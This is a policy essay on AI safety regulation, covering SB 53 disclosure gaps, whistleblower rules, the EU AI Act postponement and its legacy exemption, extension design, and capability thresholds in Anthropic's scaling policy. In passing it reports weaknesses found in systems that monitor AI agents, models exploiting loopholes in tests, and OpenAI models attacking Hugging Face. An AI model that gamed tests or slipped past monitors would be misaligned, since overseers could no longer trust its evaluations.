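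The complaint also shows how publication can help. A small non-profit with no power to demand documents found a specific discrepancy by comparing two sets of public ones, because OpenAI had committed itself to something as definite as a numbered tier. It would have been much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to "consider loss-of-control risks as appropriate", so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the right level of detail as one of the main choices facing California.

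California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article does not mention SB 53. The attorney general's office said it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. If the state needs a subpoena and a lawsuit to find out what happened, the compulsory reports are not yet giving it enough information.

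There are no official figures yet on how many incidents developers have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027, and New York's regulator must do so from 1 January 2028.

### What reports can leave out

An honest report can still omit a serious problem because the developer doesn't know about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, an evaluator who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about in the systems that monitor its AI agents.

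California and New York also let developers remove information from published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the developer initially decides what is necessary, and neither state routinely requires it to send the full version to an official. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption, so it can judge whether the published summary is fair.

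A third problem is that developers can rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer's framework bars it from releasing a model above a certain capability threshold without an outside assessment. On 1 March the company drops the rule, on 5 March it releases such a model without the assessment, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework. The company would probably have complied with its framework throughout, although anyone who read its website on the day of release would have thought the old rule still applied.

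Developers need to revise their frameworks because the models and the science of testing them change quickly. A rule that stopped them from weakening any safeguard would discourage them from trying new ones. Legislators could instead require developers to publish a change before it takes effect, which would give outsiders time to object. The EU Code requires a *changelog*, a dated list of what the company changed and why, but this too can come after the change. However, signatories must settle their framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market, so a last-minute change like the one in the example would be harder.

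Readers may also struggle to tell whether a missing report is a breach. A developer with no framework might be ignoring the law, or it might fall below the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and outsiders often can't check whether it does. New York will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed registration statements. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of who is covered, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets them.

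### Outside reviews and whistleblowers

Someone with access to a developer's records could learn much of what its reports omit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a company is following its own framework. If the framework requires a certain test before release, for example, the reviewer could read the test logs, interview the staff who ran the test, and check whether it was done before the release. The paper argues that such reviews would make companies more likely to comply and give outsiders some assurance.

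The same paper acknowledges that reviews cost money, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation. It suggests starting with a minimal version of the reviews and expanding it. Damage to reputation seems like a weak objection when a review finds a real breach, but it gives a company a reason to choose a lenient reviewer. Illinois will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, so each developer will choose its own auditor. Auditors of company accounts have long had the same conflict of interest.

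A company with a weak framework could pass such a review every year, while one with an ambitious framework might fail, so readers of an audit would need to read the framework as well.

Employees can reveal problems that a reviewer doesn't think to look for. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The protection applies if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report about what they are doing in response, and inform their directors every quarter.

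If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives.

The main limitation is that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on another product and notices that colleagues skipped a safety test may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of SB 53. The printed text of New York's amendments has no whistleblower chapter. In the EU, the Code lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy safety culture, and a separate directive protects whistleblowers.

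Whistleblowers are unlikely to provide steady supervision. Many people won't risk their careers and shares in a valuable company, even with good legal protection. But a developer that plans to misreport has to consider how many employees know, and this may deter some of the worst cases.

### When publication changes conduct

Older disclosure laws offer some evidence on whether publication makes companies behave better. The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

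Publication probably caused some of this decline. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. Other pollution laws also became stricter in these years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the inventory.

The reports may also have overstated the decline. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match the readings. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unusual pattern of digits, which suggested that companies had not measured these chemicals accurately. Factories that use less than a set amount of a chemical don't have to report it. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported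 decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting.

AI developers have more freedom than those factories. Under SB 53, a developer explains in its own framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that wants to publish less can require a large change before a new report is due and still follow its framework. Developers also design most of the tests and thresholds themselves, so they may be able to keep a model below a threshold by changing the test, without making the model safer.

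Disclosure of drinking-water quality seems to have worked better. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to report violations of health standards to their customers, and larger suppliers had to mail the reports. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations among the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%. Federal law already specified which contaminants to test for and the limit for each, so suppliers had little control over how the results looked. The reports also went directly to people who drank the water and could complain to local officials.

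Safety frameworks lack such common standards, so customers can't easily compare one company's "tier two" with another's "high". The people at risk may also have no relationship with the developer. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the attack did not depend on Hugging Face being a customer. Large business customers, insurers and investors could put pressure on developers, but they would need figures measured the same way at every company. Lawmakers could start with simple measures, such as the number of days between an incident and its discovery, or the share of promised tests that the developer finished before release.

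### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A report that explains exactly how a company's monitoring failed could help someone exploit the same weakness elsewhere. Details of a test for biological weapons might help someone make such a weapon. A competitor could also use a sufficiently detailed report to copy training methods that a developer spent heavily on. California's legislature exempted incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports from the public records law because it found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

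Confidentiality can also make reports more honest, because an engineer will probably describe a mistake more frankly to a regulator than in a document that journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will read. The EU Code encourages frankness by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Ziosi and her co-authors favour letting companies design much of their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say, but conclude that California needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. They know the subject well, but some have a stake in it, since one has since joined Anthropic and another now works at the California office that receives the reports.

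These arguments support limits on what the public sees, but they don't justify withholding information from the regulator, which can protect secrets as tax and banking authorities do. They are also weaker for old incidents whose causes the developer has fixed.

California and New York will publish only anonymised totals. Readers could learn a lot from totals covering hundreds of companies without identifying any of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The public can learn little from a total of two incidents about which developers are improving, and officials may have to remove even more detail to prevent readers from guessing which companies were involved. In most cases, officials could at least publish the dates when an incident occurred, the developer discovered it and the authority received the report. In a case like Medicare, those dates would reveal the 84-day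 delay and give an attacker almost no information.

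## Who should get more time, and on what conditions?

In July 2026 the European Union gave every provider of high-risk AI systems more time to comply with the AI Act, including providers that had done nothing to prepare. In 2023 it had given makers of medical devices more time only if they applied for certification and signed a contract with a certifier by set dates. The EU granted both extensions because companies depended on outside bodies that weren't ready, but only the medical-device rule gave companies a reason to start work early.

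### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

Under the original AI Act, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed making both dates depend on whether companies had the support they needed to comply.

Estonia's government office, Riigikantselei, circulated the proposal in a file that includes the Commission's reasons, *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025). The Commission pointed to delays with standards, national authorities and the designation of certifiers, and to a lack of guidance. The missing standards were *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn a legal requirement into concrete steps. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets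 the requirement.

The proposed delay would have worked in three steps:

1. The Commission would decide that companies had adequate support, in the form of standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
2. The duties would apply six months later to stand-alone systems and 12 months later to AI inside regulated products.
3. If the decision came too late or not at all, the duties would apply anyway from the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

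The trigger was the Commission's own judgment, as the law firm Kennedys points out in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, so publishing a standard would not by itself have started the countdown to compliance. If the Commission had decided on 1 October 2026, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 1 April 2027, eight months before the long-stop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their deadline, because the long-stop date would have come first.

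Many of those involved disliked the uncertainty. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would have no firm date for the most demanding parts of the Act. In written comments on the draft European Parliament and Council regulation, Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty, and Denmark supported definite deadlines. The long-stop dates would have limited the uncertainty, but a provider might still have had only six months' notice of the start date.

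Industry groups disagreed about when the duties should start, according to a March 2026 briefing on the European Parliament and Council negotiations. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to wait for standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Small firms probably depend more on published standards because they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out what a general requirement means.

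The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). They reached agreement on 7 May. The final law uses fixed dates instead of the Commission's readiness test, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

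The fixed dates, which are the same as the Commission's long-stop dates, give companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. Late standards are still a problem, because the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not companies have what they need. Under a recital, the Commission "should ensure" that support is available in due time, but the law makes no provision for delay.

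Some of that support will arrive late. Denmark wanted guidance at least six months before the duties applied. The final law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before stand-alone systems must comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, as of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but still advises companies not to plan on another extension.

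### Was the postponement justified?

The Commission defended the delay mainly on practical grounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first, TRT World reported. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, who called the delay inevitable because companies could hardly have met the August 2026 deadline.

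This defence is strongest for systems that need an outside certifier. A company can't lawfully sell such a system until a designated certifier has assessed it, so if none exists, even a diligent company has to stay off the market. But according to the recitals of the European Union's regulation, the only stand-alone systems that certifiers currently cover are biometric ones. A provider of hiring software, for example, assesses its own product. Without standards, that assessment is harder, and riskier because a regulator may later disagree with the provider's reading of the law, but it is still possible.

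The postponed duties also depend on standards to different degrees. According to Kennedys, they include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider may need a standard to know how accurate its hiring software must be, but it needs much less guidance to keep logs or tell customers about known weaknesses. Lawmakers could have started those simpler duties in August 2026, although companies would then have had to revise some documents when the rest took effect.

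The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept, because fixed dates were an obvious alternative, which the Council and Parliament later chose. The Commission did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to the briefing on the European Parliament and Council negotiations.

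The Commission said it did not expect the proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the requirements for high-risk systems would stay the same. But people who apply for jobs in early 2027 get no benefit from a requirement that starts that December. The European consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory both objected to the delay.

Critics also blamed lobbying. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) describes an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one event, the organisers polled participants on which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome for industry. This is good evidence that companies had more access than their critics. The shortages were still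 real, because the standards and authorities were late. But officials who mostly hear from companies may be more likely to postpone a whole set of duties than to work out which ones could start on time.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, also criticised the postponement, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. She and the consumer groups want opposite reforms, but both have reason to ask what the EU will do with the extra 16 months. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same difficulty in December 2027.

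There was a good case for postponing some duties, particularly for systems that needed certifiers. The case for postponing all of them together was weaker, and the Commission did too little analysis to support it. The delay also has a longer-lasting effect on systems that companies sell before the new dates.

### Why a delay enlarges the legacy exemption

Under the legacy exemption in Article 111 of the AI Act, one lawful sale before the new duties apply exempts later units of the same type and model from them. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design, or in August 2030 if the system is meant for public authorities.

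Suppose a company sells the first copy of a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027. It then sells the same program to hundreds of private employers over the next ten years without significantly changing its design. None of those copies has to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, every copy would have had to meet them, because they would have applied from August 2026.

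Besides giving this company 16 more months, the postponement may therefore permanently exempt every system that first goes on sale between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027 and stays unchanged. Under the original deadline, those systems would have had to comply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, also used the example of hiring software, telling Soares that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless the provider substantially alters it.

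Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the incentive to ship early is strongest for riskier systems, since those have the most obligations. A company gains more from the exemption if compliance would have been expensive, as it often will be for systems with serious weaknesses, because they need the most work.

The exemption may matter less if providers keep changing their software. Legal 500 warns companies considering an early launch that significantly changing a system's design later will bring it under the law. Many customers will want new features, and some may insist on a product that meets the latest rules. Existing data-protection and anti-discrimination laws also apply to hiring software whatever its age.

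A provider that would lose its exemption by significantly changing its product might keep an old model in service instead of releasing a better one, or describe a major update as a minor one. Regulators would then have to compare versions of the software to find out whether the exemption still applied. The provider would also have a reason to put off any safety improvement significant enough to end the exemption.

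Lawmakers could have given providers more time without enlarging the exemption. They could have kept 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems and moved only the date on which newer systems had to comply. The hiring company in the example could then have sold its program in November 2027, but would have had to bring it up to standard by 2 December.

EU legislators gave companies extra time to mark AI-generated content only for systems released before 2 August 2026. They left that cut-off unchanged, so a company gained nothing by rushing out a system afterwards. The European Commission had proposed six months for these older systems, Parliament's committees preferred three, and the final law allowed four.

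### Medical devices: more time for companies that had started

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices replaced weaker rules and required many existing products to obtain new certificates. There were too few certifiers, which the EU calls *notified bodies*, to assess the products. By October 2022, certifiers had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices that patients needed.

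Regulation (EU) 2023/607 gave makers of higher-risk devices, including many implants, until the end of 2027, and makers of lower-risk ones until the end of 2028. To get this time, a manufacturer had to meet two deadlines:

- By 26 May 2024, it had to set up a quality-management system that met the new rules and apply formally to a certifier.
- By 26 September 2024, it had to have a signed agreement with the certifier.

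The device also had to keep meeting the old rules, pose no unacceptable risk to health or safety, and not change significantly in design or purpose. Makers of older devices already had to follow the new rules on tracking problems after sale and reporting serious incidents. A manufacturer that missed either deadline generally lost the extra time.

Certifiers' counts show that manufacturers' total applications more than doubled over the following two years. The regulation probably caused some of this increase, though many companies would have applied anyway because their certificates were running out. In 2024 the EU used a similar arrangement for diagnostic tests, such as laboratory blood tests. This suggests that lawmakers thought the arrangement was workable, but also that they needed to extend another deadline.

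We don't yet know whether the extension will succeed, because its final dates are in 2027 and 2028. A signed contract shows that a manufacturer has joined the queue, but not that the certifier has enough staff to finish on time. Some companies may also have filed thin applications mainly to qualify. The EU had already postponed the start of the new regulation by a year during the pandemic.

The medical-device extension was better designed than the AI postponement in two respects. Manufacturers had to do some of the required work before they could benefit, so they couldn't gain time by waiting. The exemption was also temporary, whereas a high-risk AI system for private customers can stay exempt indefinitely as long as it isn't changed.

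Lawmakers couldn't have copied the medical rule exactly, because most providers of stand-alone AI systems don't need a certifier. They could instead have required each provider to register its system by August 2026, name the standards it was waiting for, and submit a quality-management plan and a dated schedule. Companies would have had to do most of this work eventually, though they would have complained about the extra paperwork. Since many national authorities were late, the Commission might have had to collect the documents itself.

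### Can a single AI developer apply for more time?

Article 113 of the AI Act sets one new date for each whole class of high-risk systems, and the legacy exemption is automatic. A provider doesn't have to apply for either, so it never has to explain why it needs the time or what it did with the time it already had.

Article 46 is the closest the Act comes to an extension for an individual company. It lets a national authority authorise a particular high-risk system before its conformity assessment is finished, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or public security. The grounds are the public's need for the system, so a provider can't use it merely because it ran short of money or staff.

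The EU's voluntary code allows extra days for model reports, and New York's schedule for risk summaries is negotiable, but neither changes when the main safety duties begin.

A company may also get time after it has broken the rules. The AI Office supervises certain systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets the Office accept commitments from a company during an investigation and make them binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks those commitments or supplied misleading information. If the Office finds a breach, it can also order the company to comply within a "reasonable period". It must publish both kinds of decision, including the company's name and the main content.

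This resembles the dated plans that the ozone treaty's members accept from countries in breach. It is useful for companies that are already late, but it would be better if companies that expected to miss a deadline had to tell regulators beforehand. Regulators could then require safeguards while the original deadline was still months away.

### Which shortages justify more time?

Whether a company deserves more time depends on what it lacks and whether it could have obtained it in time. The length of its backlog is a poor guide, because a company may have a lot of work left because it started late, while one that started promptly may be waiting for a single certificate.

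Late standards justify a delay for everyone who needs them, because no company can finish a European standard on its own. But the delay should cover only the duties that depend on the missing standard. It should end a set time after the standard appears, as the Commission proposed, and no later than a fixed date even if the standard never appears. Companies take part in writing these standards, so an indefinite delay would give some of them a reason to hold up the work.

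Shortages at a regulator rarely justify delaying a company's safety work. A developer can restrict access to its model weights and test its models even if the regulator has nobody to check the work. But if the regulator has to approve a product before sale, a diligent company needs either a provisional approval or more time. In the negotiations, Germany suggested giving governments longer to set up their national supervisors, or holding off legal action against governments that were late. Ireland wanted lawmakers to consider this further. Giving governments their own extension makes sense, as long as it doesn't automatically extend companies' deadlines too.

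More money would often help a regulator more than a later deadline would. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus would create work for 53 full-time staff at the AI Office and planned to fill 15 of those posts by reassigning existing employees, which left 38 to fund. If lawmakers give an authority new work without paying for the staff to do it, they are likely to face another request for delay.

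A shortage of auditors or certifiers justifies more time for companies that tried to book one early, but not for those that waited until the week before the deadline. Officials can usually tell the two apart by asking for dated applications, contracts and letters of refusal. They should also check whether the company turned down a stricter auditor that was available, especially where companies choose their own.

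Small developers have a stronger claim to extra time, since a fixed compliance cost takes up more of their budget, but they may need other help more. In the Commission's consultation, small firms called for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law. Without funding or help, a company with five engineers will have no more staff after another year. The Multilateral Fund's support for poorer countries under the ozone treaty is a better model than just excusing small companies for longer.

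If a start-up can't afford to guard the weights of a frontier model, the government could pay for secure facilities, or the company could store the weights with a provider that has them. If neither is possible, the company shouldn't train or keep such a model until it can protect the weights.

A large developer that spent its money elsewhere has the weakest claim to more time. Suppose a company has $2 billion for new computing capacity but says it can't afford a $40 million security upgrade. The upgrade would take 2% of that budget, so the company has chosen not to pay for it. If the regulator grants the extension, the company's rivals will learn that they can do the same. Lawmakers might reasonably disagree about what counts as sufficient spending, but a company that keeps expanding while postponing its safety work should have to explain why.

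Even a rich company can face a shortage that money won't solve quickly. Specialised security hardware might take 18 months to arrive, or a new data centre might need an electricity connection that only the local utility can provide. The company should get an extension if it ordered the equipment early and has no safe substitute. A company that ordered it late should have to use another supplier or reduce its operations until the equipment arrives.

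### When waiting pays

Whether a company prepares for the original deadline also depends on how likely it thinks an extension is. Suppose waiting would save a developer €10 million if the regulator extends the deadline. If the regulator refuses, fines, lost sales and rushed work would leave the developer €30 million worse off than if it had prepared on time.

Let *p* be the chance that the regulator grants the extension, *S* the saving if it does, and *R* the net loss if it refuses. The developer's average gain from waiting is:

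*pS* − (1 − *p*)*R*

Waiting pays when this is greater than zero. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*S* + *R*) > *R*, so the developer gains on average if:

*p* > *R* / (*S* + *R*)

With the figures above, the threshold is 30 / (10 + 30), or 75%. A developer that puts its chance at 80% would wait, expecting to gain €2 million on average, while one that puts it at 70% would prepare on time.

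Now suppose the regulator attaches interim duties to every extension, such as stricter access controls and monthly checks, at a cost of *I*. The developer pays this only if it receives the extension, so the saving falls from *S* to *S* − *I*. The threshold becomes:

*p* > *R* / (*S* − *I* + *R*)

If the interim duties cost €4 million, the threshold is 30 / (10 − 4 + 30), or about 83%. The table shows how it changes under other rules.

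| Saving from waiting | Net loss if refused | Cost of interim duties | Waiting pays if the chance of an extension exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €5 million | None | 33% |
| €10 million | €30 million | None | 75% |
| €10 million | €30 million | €4 million | 83% |
| €10 million | €60 million | €4 million | 91% |
| €10 million | €30 million | €10 million or more | Never |

Large penalties won't help much if companies expect an extension, because they don't expect to pay. The landmine treaty's members granted every request in 2025, and a company facing a regulator with that record might put its chances of an extension near 100%. Interim duties would still reduce the benefit of waiting, but in this example they would have to cost the company at least €10 million to remove it entirely.

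Regulators could do more by making a company's chance of an extension depend on its effort. Suppose a developer that ordered equipment and hired staff early has a 90% chance, while one that did nothing has a 20% chance. If there are no interim duties, the idle developer has a 20% chance of gaining €10 million and an 80% chance of losing €30 million. That is an expected loss of €22 million, so the developer should start work even though extensions are available. The medical-device rule worked this way, since a manufacturer that didn't apply to a certifier in time had little hope of benefiting.

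The EU's AI postponement gave providers that had done nothing to prepare the same extra time as everyone else, and imposed no interim duties in return. Lawmakers moved the date less than a week before the deadline, so a provider may reason that they could move it again. Legal 500 may be right that companies shouldn't assume another delay, but the EU's warnings won't be fully believable until it has kept to the new dates.

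This calculation leaves a lot out. A developer rarely knows its exact chances, and some can't meet the original deadline at any price. The calculation also includes only the company's money. If stolen weights could cause €1 billion of damage to other people, a regulator should care about that even if the company doesn't. Interim duties should therefore reduce the danger during the delay. Expensive paperwork would also discourage waiting, but it wouldn't protect people in the meantime.

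### What a sound extension would require

The developer in the earlier example has 24 months to secure its model weights. In month 17 it learns that a supplier will deliver essential hardware six months late, and it asks to move the deadline to month 30. The regulator should require it to apply for the extension by month 18, to leave time to check its account of the delay before the original deadline.

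The developer should have to provide evidence of what caused the delay, including the date it ordered the hardware, the supplier's delivery notice, and proof that it looked for alternatives. It should also show the regulator what it has finished so far. A developer that placed the order in month 3 has a good case for more time, but if it waited until month 16, the delay is mostly its own fault.

A company seeking more time also needs a funded plan. Its board should have approved the money, including the cost of running the new system after installation, and each remaining task should have a date and a named person in charge. A promise to seek funding next year isn't enough for a wealthy company. A smaller company could rely on a public grant, but the regulator should wait until the grant is confirmed or make the extension depend on it.

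Interim safeguards should begin when the regulator grants the extension, or earlier if the danger is serious. The developer could keep its weights at fewer sites, reduce the number of employees who can copy them, and let an outside team test its defences every month. It might also have to postpone training a more capable model, since that could raise the stakes during the delay. If the developer can't make the remaining risk acceptable, the regulator should refuse the extension or require the developer to take the model offline.

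The regulator should publish the company's name, the reason for the delay, the new deadline, the milestones and any that the company misses. It can leave out details that would help a thief, such as which defences are unfinished. The AI Office already has to publish binding commitments along with the company's name, so the EU evidently doesn't consider such publicity too harsh. Publication also lets rivals object if they had the same delivery problem and still finished on time.

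Finally, the law should cap the extra time. In this case it might allow one extension of at most six months, which would end early if the developer missed a milestone without a good reason. The cap won't force a supplier to deliver, and Russia and the United States both missed the fixed limit for destroying chemical weapons. But unlike either country, an AI developer that still can't secure its weights by month 30 can delete its copies and stop using the model until the hardware arrives, or move the copies to a facility that already meets the standard.

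## Should a deadline follow the calendar or the capability of the system?

Regulators set extensions in months, but AI models can become much more capable during an extension. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during that delay, or nearly fivefold if it doubles every seven months.

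More generally, if the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *n*/*d* during a delay of *n* months. The table applies this formula to the EU's delay and to the earlier example of a developer that must secure its model weights.

| Delay | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (longest extension in the example) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
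| 16 months (EU postponement) | 4.9 times | 16 times |
| 24 months (original deadline in the example) | 10.8 times | 64 times |

Both doubling times refer to a measure called the *time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent figure at roughly four months. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase, which means the length doubled every seven to eight months or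 faster.

These rates are hard to check for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had reached that level by May 2026.

The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can work for eight hours isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can work for four, and a short answer about a pathogen could do more harm than a week of competent programming. Safeguards may also improve during a delay. The 16-fold figure is a poor guide to the duties that the EU postponed, because software that ranks job applicants may change little in 16 months. It is more relevant to duties on frontier developers, whose newest models METR tests.

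### Three ways to start a duty

**A calendar deadline** needs no measurement, so a company and its regulator can't disagree about whether it has arrived. Companies can still avoid it by shipping a product early to qualify for a legacy exemption, or by lobbying for a postponement. The main weakness is that legislators have to guess how fast the technology will develop. In the weight-security example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might appear in month 8, and thieves would have 16 months to steal its weights before the security duty applies. If progress were slower than expected, developers would pay for safeguards before they needed them.

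**A training-compute threshold** can trigger a duty before the dangerous model exists, because a developer has to reserve chips and can therefore estimate the compute before training. The developer normally counts the compute, but outsiders can estimate it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

A developer could avoid the duty by stopping just below the threshold and improving the model in other ways. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Lawmakers can count later rounds of training towards the threshold, but the computing power customers use to run a finished model isn't training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a strict cap on training compute would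 not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

**A capability threshold** is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the hardest to measure. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic has to infer it from other evidence. Developers also mostly test their own models, and one that wanted to stay below a threshold could give its model poor instructions or too little time. Even an honest developer may get a misleading result, because some models exploit loopholes in tests.

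Developers can also change their minds about what a threshold means. Anthropic originally committed to applying stricter safeguards automatically once a model reached a certain level of autonomy. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it had in mind didn't require the stricter safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but if a legislature let companies make such decisions, it would have little control over when the duty began.

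When a capability threshold takes effect also depends on how often the developer tests. In the same revision, Anthropic moved from testing after three months of accumulated improvements to testing after six. Under the new rule, it would test sooner if *effective compute*, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, so a model could cross a threshold well before the next scheduled test.

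### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Voluntary safety frameworks offer some experience with capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and until February 2026 it was committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A safeguard was therefore due when a model became capable enough to need it, and training or deployment had to wait if the safeguard was late.

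Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. For *highly capable* models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
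- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a rival is about to release a similar model with weak safeguards, neither promise applies, so Anthropic can continue even if its own safeguards are unfinished. This could be the usual situation when several companies compete closely.

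Anthropic's reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while careless competitors continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to plan for. The argument is reasonable when competitors have equally capable models, since stopping one company may then remove little of the danger. But if every developer makes the same argument about the others, none of them will stop.

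Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether a safety argument is strong. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, provide some internal control because they must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The policy can change quickly. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. A company can therefore adapt to new evidence much faster than a legislature can, but it can also weaken its promises just as quickly.

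### Which dated goals did Anthropic meet?

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, most of which have target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress on them. The results below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped.

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
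|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping customer data could help detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Finished by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Propose policies to governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete on 8 July |
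| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
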